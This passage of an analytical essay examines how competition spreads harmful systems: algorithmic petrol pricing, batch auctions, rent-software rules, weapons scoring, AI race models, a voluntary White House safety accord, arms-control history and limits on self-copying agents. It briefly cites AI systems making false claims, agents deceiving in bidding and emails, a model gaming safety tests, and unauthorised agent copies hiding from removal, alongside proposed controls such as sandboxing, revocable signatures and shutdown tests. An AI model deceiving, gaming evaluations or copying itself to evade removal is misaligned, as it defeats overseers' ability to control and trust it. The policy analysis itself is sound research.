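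On average, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had adopted. An earlier draft by the same team (2021) found no change in two-station markets when only one station adopted. When both adopted, margins began to rise only after about a year.

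The delay suggests that the software learned something. In the draft, when both stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast matching removes the reason to cut prices. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earn €100. One cuts its margin to 8 cents and sells 1,500 litres a day, earning €120. If the other takes a week to respond, the first station gains €140 in total. If the other responds within minutes, both soon sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents and earn €80, so neither gains by cutting first.

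Hammond and colleagues say that an earlier version of these results strongly suggests the software adapted to collude. That is plausible, but nobody has seen the programs do this, and the researchers report no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. The exact figures also depend on the method. The 2021 draft, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters.

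Of these studies, only this one examines a real market. Local margins did not rise when one station adopted the software alone. They rose when its rivals had it too, and drivers paid for the increase, so the harm did not come from one station outcompeting another. Stations may well keep software that makes them more money, which would help it spread, but because of higher profits rather than success against rivals.

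### Which harms need selection

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that every system's share of use stayed fixed and ask whether the harm would still occur:

| Harm | With fixed shares |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the token market | No, because no individual agent changed |
| False claims by models trained to sell or persuade | Yes, training alone produced them |
| Denser deception by agents bidding for contracts | Yes, one agent's revision was enough |
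| Misleading emails between vending businesses | Yes, they appeared without training to win |
| Higher petrol margins | Yes, once every local station had the software |

Only the collapse in arithmetic clearly required selection among systems, and it happened in a purpose-built market. There is much more evidence that ordinary optimisation, in which a developer or an agent adjusts one system to score better, causes harm. It can also work faster. Wei and colleagues increased invented claims sixfold in only 100 training steps, while an advantage in spreading may take years to change a market.

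Selection can still make such harms more common if honest models lose customers to dishonest ones. There is little evidence that they do, because none of these experiments let real customers switch between an honest and a dishonest system over time and find out which one had misled them.

The two causes also call for different checks. A developer can detect the effects of training by testing a model before and after. In the token market, which paid only for short answers, each agent behaved the same way from the day it appeared until it went bankrupt, so before-and-after tests would have missed the problem. Somebody would have had to measure the accuracy of the whole population in each round.

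## Whether regulation and design can change what spreads

Researchers could reverse the outcome of the simulated arithmetic market by changing what they paid for. Governments, exchanges and armies can sometimes do the same in real contests. When they change what wins, owners who still want to win choose different systems. They can also limit which systems people may use, sell or copy, whether or not those systems win.

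A common objection to both approaches is that anyone who accepts a limit will lose to a rival who doesn't. This is true of only some limits, depending on how much the limit disadvantages whoever accepts it and whether it also applies to the rival.

### Auctions that remove the reward for speed

In the race to trade on old prices, the fastest firm wins because the exchange handles messages one at a time. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing that rule with frequent batch auctions. They work like this:

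1. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second.
2. It finds the price at which the number of shares people want to buy matches the number for sale.
3. Everyone who trades gets that price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange shares out the trades in proportion to the size of the orders, ignoring which came first.

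In the earlier example, the first buyer to react got shares worth £10.02 for £10.00. In an auction, several fast firms would see the news within the same interval and bid against each other until the price reached about £10.02. The seller would receive that price even if the message cancelling the offer came too late. Sellers would then have less reason to protect themselves by charging other investors more.

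A faster firm still has an advantage if the news arrives so close to the end of an interval that its rivals can't react in time. If its lead is δ and the interval lasts τ, this happens for a fraction of news equal to

δ ÷ τ

A lead of 10 millionths of a second would help a firm with only one piece of news in 10,000 if the interval is a tenth of a second. Few firms would pay millions for a faster connection that helped them so rarely, so the fastest systems should stop displacing slightly slower ones.

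Budish and his co-authors also had evidence that competition alone would not solve the problem. In their data, years of investment in speed had raised the speed a firm needed to catch these trading opportunities, but had not made the opportunities smaller or rarer.

### What happened when exchanges tried it

Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews two studies of the exchange. The first found that between 2010 and 2014, shortening the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 had mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information, but improved the market overall. The second found that after the 2020 switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient. The efficiency of the largest companies'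 share prices improved little. Faster traders captured more of the gains, while individual investors lost more on smaller companies.

This is evidence that batching has drawbacks, but Taiwan's final interval was fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and his co-authors suggested. Taiwan also switched in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, so the effects of the switch are harder to isolate.

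Batching delays trades, and no new price can form between auctions. In Aldridge's simulation, traders gained 52% more in total from an ordinary exchange than from a batch auction, partly because the auction made even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, that wait would be a twentieth of a second, which hardly matters to a pension fund. Shortening the interval keeps prices more current but brings back some of the race to trade first, so the best length is a compromise that probably differs between shares.

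Traders can also use batch auctions for purposes other than protection from faster rivals. In Europe, periodic auctions grew after new rules capped trading in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they trade. The EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market, according to Aldridge. About 80% traded halfway between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market. Many traders may therefore have wanted a legal substitute for dark pools. An auction that takes its prices from a continuous market also does not stop the race for speed there.

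The American exchange IEX chose a speed bump instead, delaying every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. The delay doesn't change who arrives first, but it gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders before a fast buyer can trade at the old price. Other orders don't get this protection, and firms can still race on other exchanges.

Most exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions voluntarily. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reports that Budish and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the money exchanges make by selling speed. An exchange that switched alone could lose that income while its rivals kept theirs, so the objection about restraint is right here. A rule covering every exchange in a country would remove most of that disadvantage. Trading firms would lose the reward for being fastest, but they would also save the money they now spend on speed.

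### Rules for pricing software

American regulators have concentrated on software that helps competitors share information. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using private data from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to train its software only on private data at least a year old. It also agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

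States have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents between them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers every industry. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations.

These rules hinder the spread of software that makes money by pooling rivals' private data. They would do much less about the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. German stations have to report their prices to a public database, so a program can learn how rivals respond without any private data. If each station buys its software independently, there may also be no agreement for a court to find.

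Regulators can also limit how often prices change. In Western Australia, petrol stations must announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, so no station can match a rival's cut within minutes. But Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, found that stations in Perth coordinated anyway. BP, the largest seller, gradually taught its rivals a pattern of weekly price rises, and margins increased. The stations did this without learning algorithms, and the published prices helped them monitor each other. A rule that blocks one way of keeping prices high can therefore leave another available.

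The objection about restraint is weak here. German margins rose only where every competing station had adopted the software, so one station that refused it could prevent the increase for all of them. That station would give up the extra profit that universal adoption might have brought, but there is no evidence in those results that its rivals would have driven it out of business.

### Scores that count more than hits

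Armies that buy weapons through contests can change which weapons win by changing the scoring rules. The Pentagon's drone competitions already reward ease of use and reliable manufacturing, and Ukraine's changes to its points system showed that crews respond to such incentives.

Suppose an army tests two targeting systems. System A identifies 90 valid targets but mistakes four civilian vehicles for military ones. System B identifies 80 valid targets and makes one mistake. If the score is

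valid targets − k × mistakes

then A wins 90 to 80 when mistakes cost nothing. B wins if each mistake costs more than 3.3 points, because 80 − k is then greater than 90 − 4k. If inspectors notice only half of the mistakes, the penalty has to exceed 6.7 points to have the same effect. A penalty that looks severe on paper may change nothing if nobody investigates what the system hit.

This kind of trade-off makes sense for reliability but is a poor way to handle lawful use. If an unlawful attack carried a fixed penalty, a system could make up for it by hitting enough additional targets. It would be better to make lawful use a condition of entry, as the Pentagon does with the origin of a drone's parts. An army would still need realistic tests, including cases where a person surrenders or a civilian walks into view, because a supplier's promise of lawful behaviour is little evidence of how its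 software will behave.

Conditions of entry can also exclude suppliers whose usage rules are stricter than the law. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came after the company refused contract terms that allowed "any lawful use". A lawful-use standard sets a minimum for what the buyer may do, but it also stops suppliers from competing by offering more restraint.

An army that chooses System B gives up ten valid targets to avoid three mistakes. Against a stronger enemy, those ten targets might matter a great deal. But a system that misidentifies civilian vehicles may also fire on the army's own vehicles, and its crews may stop trusting it. In that case, System B could be the better weapon.

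### When penalties help in an AI race

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, used evolutionary game theory to work out when AI developers need outside pressure to be safe. In their model, safe developers advance one step per round toward a prize and unsafe developers advance s steps. If an unsafe developer wins, it loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more.

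The model becomes simpler if one ignores running costs and any income earned during the race. Measured per round, as a fraction of what a safe developer would earn by winning every time, the payoffs are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) ÷ 2 |

When two safe developers compete, each wins half the time. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and finishes sooner, which raises its earnings per round, but it keeps the prize only if it avoids disaster.

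Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is greater than s(1 − p) ÷ 2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But this doesn't guarantee that safety will spread. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, safe developers earn 0.25 on average and unsafe ones earn 3s(1 − p) ÷ 4. Safety spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but competition favours the unsafe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used risk levels of 10%, 60% and 90%, which fall below, between and above the two thresholds.

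Penalties are useful when the risk is in the middle range. At a risk of 60%, a developer facing a safe rival earns 0.5 by being safe and 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 by being unsafe, but if both are unsafe, each earns only 0.3. If a regulator catches unsafe developers with probability q and removes them from the race, being unsafe against a safe rival earns 0.6 × (1 − q). This is less than 0.5 once q exceeds about 17%, so even fairly weak enforcement could make a difference.

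At a risk of 10%, the same penalty can slow useful work. Two unsafe developers each earn 1.5 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.675, so forcing both to be safe reduces their earnings by about a quarter. Forcing them is also much harder, because the regulator would have to catch unsafe developers at least 63% of the time. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), a follow-up by the same four researchers, found that punishment could reduce unsafe development in some conditions and hold back innovation in others. Rewarding safe developers avoided holding back innovation in several scenarios.

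The model includes only developers' losses. If a disaster would also kill members of the public, a 10% risk could be far too high even though both developers would accept it. Regulators also don't know p in advance, and developers have an interest in calling it low. Rewards have different weaknesses. Somebody has to pay for them and decide who deserves them, and a developer that had learned to pass safety tests without being safe could collect them too.

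The objection about restraint is strongest in this model, where a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe rival. A penalty that applies in only one country could therefore let developers elsewhere win the race. That conclusion follows from assuming that safety always slows development and that the winner takes the whole prize. If customers pay more for a safe system, or if several developers can make money at once, a safe developer can survive alongside a faster one.

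### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 promised to restrain themselves together. They are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for the most advanced models:

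- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

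The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
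| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of this is legally enforceable. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, Mascellino reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The companies have to hire auditors by a certain date, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to have a committee meet, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

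Han and his co-authors also modelled promises of this kind in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). They found that voluntary commitments could lead to good outcomes whether the risk was high or low, as long as other developers or an institution punished those who broke their word. Developers who made no promise faced no penalty, so the arrangement avoided slowing harmless work. The White House accord does not penalise developers who break their promises.

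The accord may still gain some force. A company that falsely claims in public to have met its commitments could face action under consumer protection law, and large customers could ask to see the auditor's findings. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But for now, a company could release a model despite a damning audit without breaking any rule.

The signatories risk little by taking part. A safety team and an auditor cost far less than training a leading model, and all six made the same promises, so none of them falls behind the others. Fixing the problems an auditor finds could be much more expensive, especially if it delays a release. A signatory would then have reason to worry about falling behind its rivals, including Chinese developers that never signed.

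### Weapons limits that held and limits that failed

Limits on weapons are a harder test, because a state that obeys one may risk a war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) discusses three common explanations for why some limits last: the weapon has little military value, the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, and states can tell whether others are complying. Five past limits give a rough test of these explanations.

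| Limit | Military value | Clear line | Could rivals see violations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shells that spread poison gas (1899) | Uncertain | Clear but narrow | Yes, once used | Failed in the First World War |
| Use of chemical weapons (1925) | Moderate | Clear | Yes, once used | Often held between states that could retaliate |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning (1930 and 1936) | Very high | Clear | Usually | Failed in the Second World War |
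| Air attacks on cities (1899 and later) | High | Unclear | Yes | Failed |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Fairly clear | Only partly | Has largely held |

The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had used them widely, although a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. The agreement has no inspectors, and it has probably held because armies lose little by obeying it. They can usually shoot a soldier who is close enough to blind, and they can still legally use lasers that dazzle someone temporarily.

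A limit on something useful can fail even when everybody understands it. Under rules that the main naval powers had accepted by 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the crew were safe. This meant surfacing, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and to guns on the merchant ship. Germany abandoned the rules soon after war broke out in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Violations could be verified, since sinkings were hard to hide, but restraint would have put a navy at a severe disadvantage.

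Aerial bombing was hard to restrict because it was useful and because the line between permitted and forbidden attacks was hard to draw. An 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired after five years, and several major powers refused to renew it. Later draft rules would have allowed attacks only on military targets, but many factories and ports were inside cities, and bombers often missed. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany largely avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft hit London, probably by mistake, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Within weeks Germany was attacking London night after night. One accident can end a limit that both sides had been observing if it looks the same as a deliberate violation.

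The history of chemical weapons fits the three explanations less well. The 1899 declaration prohibited shells and other projectiles whose only purpose was to spread gas. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, which Germany argued was allowed. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of gas in war, but it let states keep stockpiles and did not provide for inspections. European armies still didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, even when they were losing.

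Fear of retaliation explains this better than clarity or verification. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used chemical weapons in China, and Iraq used them against Iran and against Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Most of these victims had little ability to respond in kind. If a first attack is worth g to the attacker and retaliation would cost L, then a state holds back when

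chance of retaliation × L > g

A state that gives up using gas but keeps the ability to retaliate has not made itself defenceless. This answers the objection about restraint for such a state, but not for one that could never retaliate.

A stricter treaty took effect in 1997. It banned the weapons themselves and required inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspections didn't stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. But inspectors did establish that the attacks had taken place, and very few other states have chemical weapons today.

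A weapon's military value seems to be the best single guide to whether states will accept limits on it, but states judge that value differently as threats change. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland accepted the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines for years while war seemed unlikely. In 2025 they announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

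Five cases are also too few to separate these explanations, and historians tend to choose famous successes and failures. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple rules, since the ban on blinding lasers didn't need verification and a clear line wasn't enough to restrain submarine warfare.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions need the consent of all 128 members, and those opposed included the United States, which preferred voluntary standards, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough.

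The members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an agreement. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to start negotiations immediately.

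Autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than blinding lasers in their military value. Jamming can defeat a drone that needs a pilot's approval for every attack, so a total ban on autonomy would require an army to give up weapons when it most needed them.

The line between permitted and banned weapons is also hard to draw. The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone with terminal guidance falls outside that description because a pilot still selects the target. But a software update might let the same drone select targets without a pilot. Inspectors could find no difference in the aircraft, and an army could install the banned software on the day a war began.

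A narrower limit might have a better chance. States could ban weapons that choose individual people as targets without a human decision, while still allowing autonomous defences against missiles. Stop Killer Robots wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Armies would lose less from such a ban than from giving up autonomy altogether, although Ukraine's rewards for hitting infantry suggest that the banned weapons would be in demand. States would also need a way to check compliance. They could keep secure records of who approved each attack, but a government accused of breaking the rules would have little reason to hand them over.

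The 98 states could negotiate a treaty by themselves, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. It would not bind the United States or Russia, but it could still limit where the weapons spread, because many of those states buy drones from abroad and could refuse to buy banned ones. Whether the objection about restraint holds would then depend on the buyer's situation. A country with peaceful neighbours could join with little risk, while one that expected an invasion might leave the treaty, as the Baltic states left the landmine ban.

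### Limiting what can be copied

Controls on copying have to work in advance, because software can spread before anyone agrees it is dangerous. Müller and colleagues take their precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that when experts disagree about a risk that might include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome experts consider possible.

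The declaration's wording is easier to defend than a rule of acting on the worst expert forecast, because it calls only for measures that are worth their cost. Acting on the worst forecast could justify almost any restriction, including ones that blocked useful safety research. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without permission meets the declaration's standard, since few businesses need such agents.

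Rana and Singh object that regulators can't control AI systems that evolve until they can say which systems those are. In their July 2026 letter they call for developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, much like a breeder's pedigree book. These would cover each agent's instructions, memories, tools, fine-tuned versions and settings. They also want developers to meet certain conditions before release:

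- The agent can't rent computing power or launch new copies of itself without supervision.
- Each version carries a digital signature that the developer can revoke.
- The agent runs in an isolated environment, and somebody independent logs its riskiest actions.
- The agent passes tests showing that people can still shut it down in unfamiliar conditions.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to check. The last is much vaguer, because Rana and Singh don't say how many tests are enough or how different the conditions should be. They call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers, so a regulator would still have to set the thresholds.

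One possible number comes from the study of epidemics. If R is the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it, then

R = new copies per day × days until removal

Suppose each copy makes another one every ten days and defenders remove copies after five days on average. Each copy then makes an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 new copies before it is removed, so R is 0.5. A thousand escaped copies would produce 500 more, then 250, and so on, adding about 1,000 before they died out. Controls therefore don't have to be perfect to work. But if one variant hides well enough to last 15 days, its R is 1.5, and its numbers grow by half in each generation. Each of the thousand additional copies is another chance for such a variant to appear, so limits on how agents rewrite themselves matter as well as fast removal.

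Phone makers already use signatures of the kind Rana and Singh propose. Apple, for example, can revoke a developer's certificate and stop its apps from running on ordinary iPhones. This works because one company controls what the phones accept. But computing power for AI comes from many providers, and all the important ones would have to refuse unsigned agents. Thieves can also steal certificates. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, carried valid certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

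A provider that checked signatures would probably lose few honest customers, since signing an agent takes little effort. It might lose dishonest ones to a less careful competitor. The commercial loss would be small, but the competitor could end up hosting the agents the rule was meant to stop. Governments would therefore need to make providers liable for what they host, or get other providers to cut off those that don't check.

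None of this helps with models that people have already downloaded, since the developer can't revoke them and users can delete the models' lineage records. Limits on copying such models have to apply before release, as Anthropic's early restrictions on Mythos Preview did. But a developer that doesn't publish its models loses some users to those that do, so restraint is a disadvantage in the part of the AI market where control over copying is weakest. A shared rule on publishing the most capable models would reduce that disadvantage, but it would need to include the Chinese companies that release many of the leading open models, and none of them signed the White House accord.
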